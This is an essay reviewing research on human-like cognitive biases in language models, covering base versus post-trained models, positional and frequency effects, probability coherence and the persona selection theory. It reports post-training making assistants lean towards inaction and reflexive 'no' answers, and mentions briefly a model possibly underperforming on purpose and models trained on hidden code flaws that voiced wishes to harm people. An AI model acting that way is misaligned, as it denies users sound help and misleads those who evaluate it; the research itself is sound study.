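An easier approach is to compare base models with the assistants that developers made from them. If human text is the source, the bias should be present before post-training. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of base and post-trained versions of GPT-3, Google's T5 and Mistral-7B, found little sign of bias in the base versions.

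One of their tests measured the certainty effect, people's preference for a sure outcome. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. But when the choice is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, most people choose the $4,000 gamble. The bias score for this test was how much more often a model chose the $3,000 option when it was certain than when its chance was 25%.

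| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The paper reports a similar rise in belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. A base model's score near zero can mean that it was not really answering the question, so these rises don't prove that post-training created the two biases. When choosing between products in another test, for example, the base GPT-3 nearly always picked whichever option came last. On the logic problems, the GPT models became more biased as they became more accurate, perhaps because a model has to follow an argument to some extent before its content can mislead it.

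The certainty score of the base version of Mistral-7B also rose, from 0.03 to 0.31, when the prompt included a few examples of unrelated choices with answers. This was about the same as the post-trained version's score without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. At least one base model therefore had a bias that did not appear when the prompt had no examples.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two influences by swapping the post-training data of two base models, OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and T5-11B. The original developers had paired OLMo with Tulu-2 and T5 with Flan. Both datasets are collections of example instructions with answers. Tulu-2 consists largely of conversations, and Flan covers more than a thousand language tasks.

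The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times, changing only the random seed between repeats, which sets the order of the examples and some of the starting values. To save computing time, they trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They then scored the twelve models on 32 biases, 30 of them from the collection by Malberg and colleagues.

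Each model's 32 scores work like coordinates, so any two models are a measurable distance apart. If the base model determines the biases, models with the same base should lie close together. The silhouette score measures how well a given grouping fits. For each model, a is the average distance to the others in its group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

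The average over all models can range from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the groups are hardly separate. Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. A standard algorithm that could form any two groups also reached 0.104.

Even so, 0.104 is a low score. Models with the same base were on average about 11% closer together than models with different bases. For models with the same instruction data, the figure was about 4%. The base model mattered more than the instruction data, but neither accounted for most of the variation.

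Chance also strongly affected the results. The three versions of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 on status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. With only one training run per combination, the measured bias could have been in either direction.

The result also held for six assistants that other groups had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, as instruction data. When the researchers compared these models scenario by scenario, grouping by base model gave 0.096 and grouping by instruction data gave 0.014. The same scenario-level comparison of OLMo and T5 had given 0.066 and 0.034.

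### Why "from pretraining" does not yet mean "copied"

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases mainly originate in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. Even if that is right, two base models differ in more than the human text they learned from. T5 is larger than OLMo, splits text differently, and learned by filling in gaps rather than by predicting what comes next. T5 also processes the whole question in both directions before it answers, while OLMo works from left to right. Any of these differences might change how strongly an irrelevant number or the order of two options affects a model's answer.

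Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B are a closer comparison because they have similar designs and sizes. But their developers have not released the training text, so outside researchers cannot trace a difference in bias to a difference in that text.

The scores also complicate the idea that models copy human biases. The table gives the scores for six of the 32 biases, averaged over the three seeds. The researchers treat a score between −0.088 and +0.088 as too close to zero to count as a bias.

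| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| In-group favouritism | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Hindsight | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

Belief bias, for example, depends on the base model. With either set of instruction data, OLMo scored about −0.2 and T5 scored about +0.1. But OLMo's scores are opposite to the usual human bias, so it can't simply have copied them from people who have that bias. The same is true of the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they own it, which was negative in all four combinations of base model and instruction data.

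Framing and in-group favouritism are better candidates for copying because they went in the human direction in every combination. Clustering mostly misses such biases because it detects only differences between models, and an error found in nearly all human text would affect both base models alike. These are the errors that should remain after averaging, so a silhouette score could be low even if copying were widespread.

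A shared direction doesn't prove copying either, since the models also share much of their design. Arithmetic-GPT, a small model trained only on calculations, developed internal representations that help predict people's choices between gambles.

Clustering also misses any effect of post-training that both instruction collections share. If Tulu-2 and Flan both taught models to be cautious, swapping one for the other would not reveal it. Neither collection covers training on human ratings, which most chatbots go through. So the finding that the base model matters more than the choice between these two collections doesn't rule out large effects from post-training as a whole.

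To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to train base models of the same design on different collections of writing and then give them identical post-training. Itzhak and colleagues considered training base models from scratch but ruled it out as too expensive.

### Biases that post-training adds

Some biases appear to come from post-training. In *Instructed to Bias*, the certainty score in the GPT-3 family rose from 0.24 in a version trained on instructions to 0.67 in one that also learned from human ratings. OpenAI had not published all the differences between these versions, so the ratings may not be the only reason for the rise.

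*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Dolan (2025) describes its four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and four assistants (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) received 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation.

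People tend to prefer inaction to action, which is called omission bias. In the dilemmas, the assistants showed this bias much more strongly than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

The assistants also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. An assistant with this bias answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also when asked whether to stay on the call. People's answers varied somewhat with the wording but did not show this pattern. Both biases appeared again in reworded dilemmas and in everyday conflicts taken from Reddit.

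The final study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. Neither bias appeared in the base model or in Centaur, a version trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that the effort to make the model a good chatbot had caused the biases.

The base model's result alone would be weak evidence, since a base model may score near zero simply by not answering the question. Centaur's result is more informative because it was trained to answer as people do. If omission bias of this strength came from imitating people, Centaur should have shown it too. The lean towards "no" is even harder to explain as imitation, because the people in these studies did not show it.

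People tend to agree with whatever a survey question states, by an estimated 10%. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, examined five assistants' answers to questions about legal texts and concludes that the models, at least in English, favour the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement.

The counts in the paper, however, show that four models leaned towards "yes", as people do, and that GPT-4o was close to even. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of the questions "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so the two wordings together should produce 3,394 "yes" answers for the 3,394 English items. The four models gave between 4,076 and 4,414, and GPT-4o gave 3,335.

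Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing "no" answers to the "disagree" question with rejections of the statement in a neutral question. But answering "no" to the "disagree" question means accepting the statement. The models may lean towards "yes" because they copy human agreeableness, or because they give too little weight to the word "disagree", which would be a limitation.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates several causes of bias that a simple yes-or-no question mixes together. A model may favor the word "yes" or "no", the option listed first or last, or affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang asked ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas, more than 1.3 million times in all, and varied these features independently. Scores range from −1, when a model always answers "no" to both of two opposite questions, to +1, when it always answers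 "yes" to both.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" first. The paper's breakdown implies a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, measures the model's bias towards the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias towards whichever option came last. When the options were A and B instead of "yes" and "no", the model had no clear tendency to affirm or reject what the question proposed.

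OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off, seemed almost unbiased on the ordinary yes-or-no questions, with a score of −0.08. With neutral labels, it leaned towards the affirmative by 0.42, so it tended to answer both that it approved of an action and that it opposed it. Reasoning roughly halved that lean. Reasoning also brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no score 0.70 closer to zero.

All of these models learned from human text, yet they differ in the direction of their bias. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, was biased toward "yes" where Sonnet 4.5 was biased toward "no". If the models had simply copied one shared human habit, their biases would run in the same direction. Huang did not test base models, so the differences could come from post-training, the models' design or their training text.

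The answer format also affects what one can infer about a model's moral views. Huang let most of the models state their decisions in their own words and used other models to classify the replies. These decisions broadly agreed with separate ratings of how acceptable each action was, with a typical correlation of 0.87. A model that answers "no" to both versions of a question may still have a fairly stable view of the dilemma that the yes-or-no format doesn't show.

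## How can human-like biases arise without copying?

Language models may make the same mistakes as people without copying them, because both work on similar tasks or under similar limits. Two students can likewise give the same wrong answer in an exam because the question invites it. To test this explanation, researchers can train a model on data that contain no human choices, or predict an error from the way models work and check whether it appears.

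### A model that learned only arithmetic

In *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small model on one million equations, such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93, and no natural language. The model, Arithmetic-GPT, has about 10 million parameters. Calculating the average value of a gamble uses the same operations as these equations.

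In the main version, numbers appeared about as often as they do in everyday life. Small amounts were far more common than large ones, as in debits from British bank accounts, and probabilities near 0 or 1 were more common than those near one half. Another version spread the numbers evenly, and some versions scrambled the plus and minus signs of the answers.

The researchers then froze the model and gave it the calculations for pairs of gambles from choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 problems with answers from more than 15,000 people. They recorded the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes just before predicting the next symbol. They fitted a regression, a formula that used these numbers to predict the share of people who chose each gamble. R² is the share of the variation in human choices that the formula explains.

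| Source of the representations | R², all problems | R², problems held back from fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 69.3% | 56.4% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, realistic numbers, scrambled signs | 61.4% | 38.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters), problems as text | 66.2% | 54.0% |

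The two columns use different fitting methods, so figures are comparable only within a column. On all problems, prospect theory (Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice) reached 51.5%, and the difference in average value between the gambles reached 31.6%.

Learning correct arithmetic clearly helped, since the version with scrambled signs did little better than the untrained model on the held-back problems. Realistic number frequencies added only about one and a half percentage points over evenly spread numbers.

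But Arithmetic-GPT itself never chose a gamble. The regression was trained on human choices, so it could learn people's distortions from them if the representations carried enough information about the amounts and probabilities. If the model had picked the gamble it calculated to be worth more, it would rarely have been wrong. On new equations with realistic numbers, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 98%.

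In another analysis, which did not use human choices, Zhu and colleagues reduced the representation of each number to a single value and plotted it against the number. The curve flattened as gains grew and was steeper for losses, with a loss weight of 1.4, compared with a classic human estimate of 2.25. The realistic frequencies did matter here, since the other versions' curves were less human-like. This may be because a model with more practice on small amounts learns to distinguish them more finely.

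This is better evidence that a human-like distortion can arise without copied choices. Still, uneven spacing between numbers is not the same as an aversion to losing money, particularly in a model that does arithmetic correctly. The training data also slightly reflected human language, because the realistic probabilities followed how often people use English phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain".

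### Does reading in order make bias unavoidable?

The order in which a system takes in information is a second source of shared errors, because each token (a word or piece of a word) in a standard language model can draw only on earlier ones. An attention weight measures how much one token draws on another, and the weights for all the tokens that a given token draws on add up to one.

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, use these weights to define the "positional privilege" of position j:

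Φ(j) = Σ A(i, j)

A(i, j) is the average weight that position i gives to position j, and the sum runs over all layers and all positions i from j to the end of the text. If a one-layer model reads a four-token text and each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and earlier positions, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, while the last receives only 1/4. The gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the text's length.

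Wu and colleagues use this asymmetry to derive theorems that they say show certain biases are mathematically inevitable. One theorem concerns primacy, the tendency to favour early information. They count a model as having this bias if reversing the order of its inputs changes its answer, so a model that favoured the last item would also count. Their proof that some reversal must change the answer also assumes that the output depends on position, which is nearly the same as what they set out to prove.

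Early positions do not always have more privilege either. In a text of three tokens, suppose the second and third both direct almost all their attention to the second. The second token then receives a total attention of nearly 2, and the first receives barely more than 1. The proof does not account for such cases because it cancels terms that are equal only under special conditions, such as evenly spread attention.

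According to another theorem, on anchoring, the model's answer must carry some information about any anchor that comes before the question. The argument is that attention carries a trace of the anchor into the model's representation of the question. But later layers could cancel or ignore that trace. A model that reads "87" and then always answers "4" to "What is 2 + 2?" has processed the anchor, yet its answer carries no information about the anchor. An answer could also carry information about an anchor by moving away from it, which is the opposite of anchoring.

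Wu and colleagues put the minimum leakage for a typical model at about 3.2 nats, a unit of information. In their experiment, the anchor for each question can take only two values, so an answer can carry at most 0.69 nats of information about it. They call their figure an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is more than four times this maximum, which is too high even for a rough estimate.

A third result concerns how many runs it takes to remove order effects by averaging the model's answers over every possible order. Ten items have 3,628,800 orders, but by their formula, a random sample of 2,500 runs brings the typical error down to one percentage point even in the worst case. Alternatively, a program could sort the ten items alphabetically before the model reads them, so that the answer no longer depends on the order in which a user listed them. This would take only one run, but some items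 might still get more weight than they deserve.

The proofs therefore don't establish that the bias is "unavoidable", but experiments in the same paper offer some evidence about how common it is. Twelve older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, answered numerical questions after reading eight sentences, one of which contained an irrelevant anchor. Earlier anchors had more influence. An exponential curve accounted for 89% of the variation, compared with 81% for a power law and 74% for a straight line. The exponential shape was an added assumption, since evenly spread attention would give a different curve.

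Wu and colleagues then predicted that the position of an anchor should have an effect of 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations in people. The decay rate from the language models contributes a factor of only 0.05 to this prediction. They multiplied it by a constant of roughly 7 to 11, which they had calibrated on earlier anchoring studies with people.

In the first human study, 289 people made eight estimates, such as the length of the Mississippi, and saw an anchor either before or after some background information. The score was the distance from the estimate to the anchor, divided by the distance from the true value to the anchor, so a lower score meant stronger anchoring. As predicted, anchoring was stronger when the anchor came first, with an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.68 when it came later. The paper reports the size of this effect as 0.52 standard deviations, inside the predicted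 range, but its own averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79, outside that range.

In the other study, 175 people memorised either two or six digits while they made their estimates. Memorising six digits strengthened the effect of anchor position. That effect was also larger among the third of participants with the lowest working-memory scores (0.61 standard deviations) than among the third with the highest (0.24). Limited memory seems to contribute to order effects in people. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, language models lack that limit, so these results can't show why models anchor.

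### Order effects without human text

*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) provides more direct evidence about models. Language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle, and people remember lists in a similar way. To test whether this pattern requires training on human text, the researchers trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns.

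In one task, models with the designs of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 had to repeat the whole list in any order. They learned to do this almost perfectly and usually began with the first items. In another task, they had to repeat only the last one to seven items, and they became better at recalling the end of the list. When the GPT-2 models learned both tasks together, their accuracy dipped in the middle of the list, although no human author had shown them this pattern.

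The model's design also mattered. T5, which reads the whole input in both directions, was equally likely to start anywhere in the list. This may partly explain why T5 and OLMo kept different biases when Itzhak and colleagues swapped their instruction data. In the GPT-2 models, disrupting the layers that directed unusually strong attention to the first token removed the advantage of early items.

These experiments support the idea that similar demands on memory can produce similar errors, but they also suggest that these errors are not inevitable. All the GPT-2 and Llama models process text from left to right, but the tasks they were trained on determined whether they favoured early or late items. The Llama model, which was the largest, still recalled nearly the whole list after training on both tasks.

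### Answers that resemble likely text

Some errors come from the task of predicting text, even when the text contains no such errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the prompt, and P(answer) measures how common the answer is as text. If only one answer fits, its frequency shouldn't matter. But when the model's estimate of the fit is uncertain, its output will tend to favor common text.

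Suppose a model has to decode a message, and the correct sentence fits the code nine times better than a wrong one. If the wrong sentence is 20 times more common in text, the odds favour the wrong sentence by 20 to 9. A model that could read the code perfectly would give the wrong sentence zero probability, however common it was.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely string of words. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely. It also counted 30 letters correctly but answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 is the more common number in text.

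Language models also make more errors on rare tasks. When decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 12 places, which is much less common online than a shift of 13, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". McCoy and colleagues claim only that such cases are harder for language models, not impossible.

These errors are only partly copied from people. The model learned from human text which sentences are common, but it did not learn from people to decode ciphers wrongly. The same tendency to favor common text could make a choice look biased. A model that could not work out whether a coin bet was worth taking might give whichever reply was more common in similar text, even if nobody in its training text had refused a bet like that one.

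OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason, still showed the effect when McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* On the same kind of cipher, its accuracy was 47% for the least likely answers and 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning for unlikely answers, including some it got right.

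*Embers of Autoregression* is a "computational-level" explanation, in the terms of *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which means that it derives the errors from the problem a model has to solve, without describing what happens inside. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a mechanism for part of the effect. In the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models they examined, the frequencies of single tokens lie along one direction in the space of numbers from which the model computes its next token. The model's prediction then splits into two factors:

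P(token) ∝ frequency(token)^λ × fit(token)

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on overall frequency, from no effect at λ = 0 to full effect at λ = 1. In a Llama model, λ was lower after "In the Louvre, we can find the" than after the less informative "In this world, we can find the". It also fell as the model read further into a coherent article, but stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words.

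Liu and colleagues then changed λ directly while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 1,536 school maths problems. Multiplying λ by 0.65 removed 14.3% of the errors, raising accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. In one problem, the unmodified model divided cookies among four invited friends and left out the host. It had followed "There are 4 friends" with a comma, a very common token. With λ reduced, it wrote "invited" instead and then counted the host.

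A change of the same size in a random direction only made the model worse, so the frequency direction seems to have caused some of the errors. The setting of 0.65 was the best of several tried on these problems, so the result may overstate the improvement. In a wider test of nine models, each improved at its best setting, but only two improvements were statistically significant. Larger models generally relied less on frequency, as did 12 of 13 versions with further training for reasoning or mathematics.

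### Probability estimates from a few samples

People's probability estimates often contradict one another. For example, the probability that tomorrow will be rainy plus the probability that it will be cold but not rainy should equal the probability that it will be rainy or cold, but people's estimates often don't add up this way. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used sums like this to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models on 24 pairs of events. The models' estimates broke the rules of probability in the same pattern as people's.

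To explain the pattern, Zhu and Griffiths turn to a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that people imagine a small number of cases, N, and combine the result with a prior belief that favours neither outcome. If the underlying probability is θ and the prior has strength β, the average estimate is

(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this becomes 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls every estimate towards one half. If the underlying probabilities are 0.4 for rainy, 0.3 for cold but not rainy, and 0.7 for rainy or cold, the estimates average 0.42, 0.34 and 0.66. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.10 higher. More samples would shrink this discrepancy.

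The theory also predicts that repeated estimates vary most near one half, and the models' estimates showed this pattern. In each model family, the larger model was more coherent. But a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits the results equally well. A model could also have learned from human text to avoid extreme probabilities.

Applying this theory to language models requires strong assumptions. Zhu and Griffiths treat next-word prediction as inference about a hidden probability. To do this, they assume that word order can be ignored, which they concede may not hold for individual tokens, and that the model's reports match what it has inferred. The experiment does not identify a part of the model that draws samples.

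Later studies give the theory mixed support. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update their beliefs on evidence more consistently. This fits with a limit easing, but doesn't identify the limit. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracted coherent probabilities from models' internal representations. Some information may therefore be lost when a model puts its estimate into words, although the method imposed the rules of probability on what it extracted.

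Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a harder test on seven recent models. In one of its problems, a newspaper reports that a factory will stay open, and its past record suggests a 25.8% chance that it is a careful source. The factory has an 11.4% chance of closing if the paper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall chance of closing should therefore be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

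Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation and compared each model's direct answer with the sum of the probabilities it gave for the parts. On average, the two differed by 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In four of the seven models, inconsistencies persisted when Potash reworded the question, though they were small in GPT-6.1 Sol.

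The pattern of these inconsistencies is evidence against a single sampling habit common to all models. Across the same problems, direct answers tended to exceed the sum for Claude Haiku 5.5 and fall short of it for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If every model had similar underlying beliefs and pulled its estimates towards one half, a given problem should produce inconsistencies in the same direction for all of them. One might also expect longer reasoning on the same question to go with more coherent answers if extra reasoning supplied extra samples, but it did not.

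### Errors that human text does not contain

The pull towards common text and the differences between models are both problems for the view that models simply reproduce human errors. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* that "biased text in, biased text out" does not explain which biases appear, how models produce them, or why models have biases that people lack. A system that only copied human language should not have these additional biases.

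Their alternative starts from a theory that people can be good at using information but poor at checking where it came from. On this view, a language model accurately learns the patterns in its data but doesn't check whether the data are reliable or adjust when they aren't. The theory predicts five kinds of error: trusting invalid sources, giving weight to repetition, neglecting base rates, favouring whatever has the most written about it, and confusing patterns in groups with patterns in individuals.

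Repetition in text could lead a model to double-count arguments even if none of the writers did. Suppose three collections of text discuss whether to raise military spending. Each contains the same four arguments in favour and the same two against, and four further arguments against appear in only one collection each. There are six distinct arguments against and four in favour, but a model that counted every appearance would count 12 in favour and 10 against, and would lean towards raising spending.

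This is a good reason to doubt that copying explains every bias, but it does not show that any particular human-like bias has another source. For instance, copied loss aversion and too much weight on repeated arguments can both shape the same answer. Scholten and colleagues accept that copying is part of the explanation and that their theory probably can't cover all biases. They also describe the predictions about popularity and groups as exploratory.

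This account still depends on human text, because the repetition is in the text. The model adds its way of weighing that text.

### What resource rationality would require

Several of these papers suggest that the errors are sensible responses to limits. Calling a bias resource-rational requires stating which resource is limited and what is given up by using it, and then proving that no other available procedure does better. The sampling theory can meet this standard in a simple case.

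Suppose someone has to estimate a probability that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and can draw N yes-or-no samples. If they report the share of samples that came out "yes", their average squared error is 1/(6N). If they first add one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no", as the Bayesian Sampler does with β = 1, the error falls to 1/(6(N + 2)).

With eight samples, the average squared error is about 0.021 for the plain share and 0.017 for the adjusted estimate. The contradictions described above are in this case a by-product of the best procedure, because for each question taken alone, no other use of the same samples has a lower average squared error than the adjusted estimate. If each sample drawn adds a penalty equal to 1/600 of squared error, eight is also the best number to draw, because a ninth would reduce the average squared error by less than that penalty.

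Nobody has made this argument for a language model's probability estimates. To make it, someone would have to identify what corresponds to a sample inside the model, measure how much computation it takes, and show that the model combines its samples in the best way.

Wu and colleagues call order effects resource-rational because averaging over all orders takes too much computation. But they compare the biased procedure with only that alternative and leave out ones that need less computation, such as sorting the items first. Salvatore and colleagues come closer to showing that a bias is resource-rational, since they specify both the task and the design of the model. But training a model until it performs well does not prove that no model of the same size could do better.

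One better procedure within the same limits is enough to refute such a claim. Multiplying λ by 0.65 requires almost no extra computation, and it removed about a seventh of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's errors on the maths problems. The model's usual reliance on common words was therefore not the best use of its resources on those problems. It might still be the best setting on average over all the text the model has to predict, but establishing that would require measuring how the change affects the rest of that text.

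## When a model errs, is it the character or the system that errs?

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the system that produces the text may be unable to find the right one, or it may be able to find it but portray a character who gets it wrong. Similarly, when a character in a novel makes a mistake, the novelist may share the mistake or may have written it deliberately. One theory of AI assistants starts from this comparison.

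### The Assistant as a character in a story

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, sets out the theory that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a base model can portray. According to the theory, the traits of this character, the Assistant, largely explain how the chatbot behaves.

They do not claim the idea is original. In 2022 Jacob Andreas described language models as models of the agents who write text, and the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the base model, a "simulator", from the characters it simulates. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described a chatbot's conversation as role-play.

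Under the theory, rewarding a single reply also makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would have given it. This could produce a bias that nobody trained. Suppose a system gives equal weight to two versions of the Assistant, a cautious one who refuses the coin bet in 90% of runs and a bold one who refuses in 10%, so that it refuses in half of all runs. Developers then reward it for advising a user to keep emergency savings, which the cautious version would do 90% of the time and the bold one 30%. By Bayes' rule, the odds move to 3 to 1 in favour of the cautious version, and refusals rise to 70%. A second such reply brings the odds to 9 to 1 and refusals to 82%, although neither training example involved a bet.

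Marks and colleagues think this strictly Bayesian picture is somewhat too strong, partly because post-training also creates a few internal features that the base model lacks. But they cite several cases in which narrow training changed a model's general character. In one, researchers trained models to put security flaws into code when no one had asked for them, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This side effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code.

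A sceptic could object that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean well, so the theory would also have fitted a harmless result. The effect of the explicit request is stronger evidence for the theory, because the code was essentially the same, but supplying a flaw on request suggests a different character from hiding one.

### Water boils at 50°C

Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. Marks and colleagues consider three explanations. The author may know the right figure but want the character to be wrong, or may want the character to be right but not know the figure. Or the author may have another purpose, such as sending readers a coded message in the digits. Only the third explanation would count against their theory, because in the first two the author is still trying to portray the character.

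These cases correspond roughly to a simulated bias, an own limitation and an own preference.

| Explanation | Water boils at 50°C | 9.11 is greater than 9.9 | Refusing the coin bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bias | The author wants the character to be wrong | The model portrays someone who would make this mistake | The model portrays a cautious Assistant |
| Own limitation | The author doesn't know the figure | The system mishandles decimals | The system combines the two outcomes badly |
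| Own preference | The digits carry a coded message | The system errs on purpose, perhaps to seem less capable | The system avoids losses whichever character it portrays |

The categories can overlap. If the author believes the 50°C figure because every book she has read contains it, her error is both a copy and a limitation. A model's output can also stop portraying a character without reflecting any aim of the system. When researchers asked assistants to repeat a word such as "company" many times, the output eventually broke down into something like the original training text.

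Assistants that can do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to limits of the underlying system, which is plausible because developers want the Assistant to be good at arithmetic. The limit could be quite narrow, since 9.11 does come after 9.9 in software version numbers, and a system that confused the two conventions could make this mistake and still solve hard equations. Showing that the model erred on purpose would require further evidence, such as errors that appear only when a high score would have consequences for the model.

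In another of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to say whether 3 + 5 = 8. It confirmed the sum in its written reasoning, began its answer with "No", and then corrected itself. The system had the right answer, so ignorance of arithmetic can't be the cause. Marks and colleagues guess that the system had learned two things about the Assistant that conflict here: that it is knowledgeable, and that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because they look like trick questions. On this account, the "no" comes from the character, while the contradiction comes from the system's failure to portray the character coherently.

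Explanations of this kind make the theory hard to refute, because a human-like error counts as good portrayal and an error no human would make counts as clumsy portrayal. The theory is easier to test if it must also predict how errors change as models improve. The system's own limitations should then ease, while its portrayal of a human-like character, including the character's errors, should become more faithful.

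Older models followed both trends. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave twelve models from four developers classic psychology questions, some about preferences and some about beliefs. In one preference question, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a paired question, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both questions, yet most people take the certain option in the first and the gamble in the second.

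Claude 2 gave a human-like answer to one of six questions about preferences, and the later and larger Claude 3 Opus did so on four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten questions about beliefs correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings made the preferences more human-like, and that more data and computation improved the beliefs. This would fit the idea that the biased preferences come from the character and the mistaken beliefs from limits of the system. But there were few questions, and developers changed many things between versions.

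### Giving the model a different character

If a bias belongs to the character, a different character should change it. An early experiment of this kind is Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. They asked Vicuna-13B, an early open assistant, to choose between two slot machines as if it were a person of a certain age. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the average payouts were different in every game. They then fitted the choices to the formula

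P(machine 1) = Φ(w × V + u × U)

V is the estimated difference in average payout between the machines, U is the difference in how uncertain those estimates are, and Φ converts the total into a probability. A large w means the player sticks with the machine that has paid best, while a large u means the player tries the less familiar one. As the portrayed age rose from 2 to 20, w rose, u fell and average winnings increased. Between 20 and 60, winnings did not change significantly. Psychologists have likewise found that children explore more than adults.

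In another test, ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car, and a separate program used the descriptions to identify cars in photographs. The program was correct about 4% of the time with descriptions in the style of a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time with those in the style of a 20-year-old. The same system wrote both sets, so the poor descriptions are weak evidence of what it knew about cars.

A model can play a character less able than itself, but playing an expert doesn't give it abilities it lacks. Vicuna generally did better on exam questions when it answered as an expert in the subject than as an expert in something else. On high-school macroeconomics, where its answers were close to guesswork, the choice of expert made little difference.

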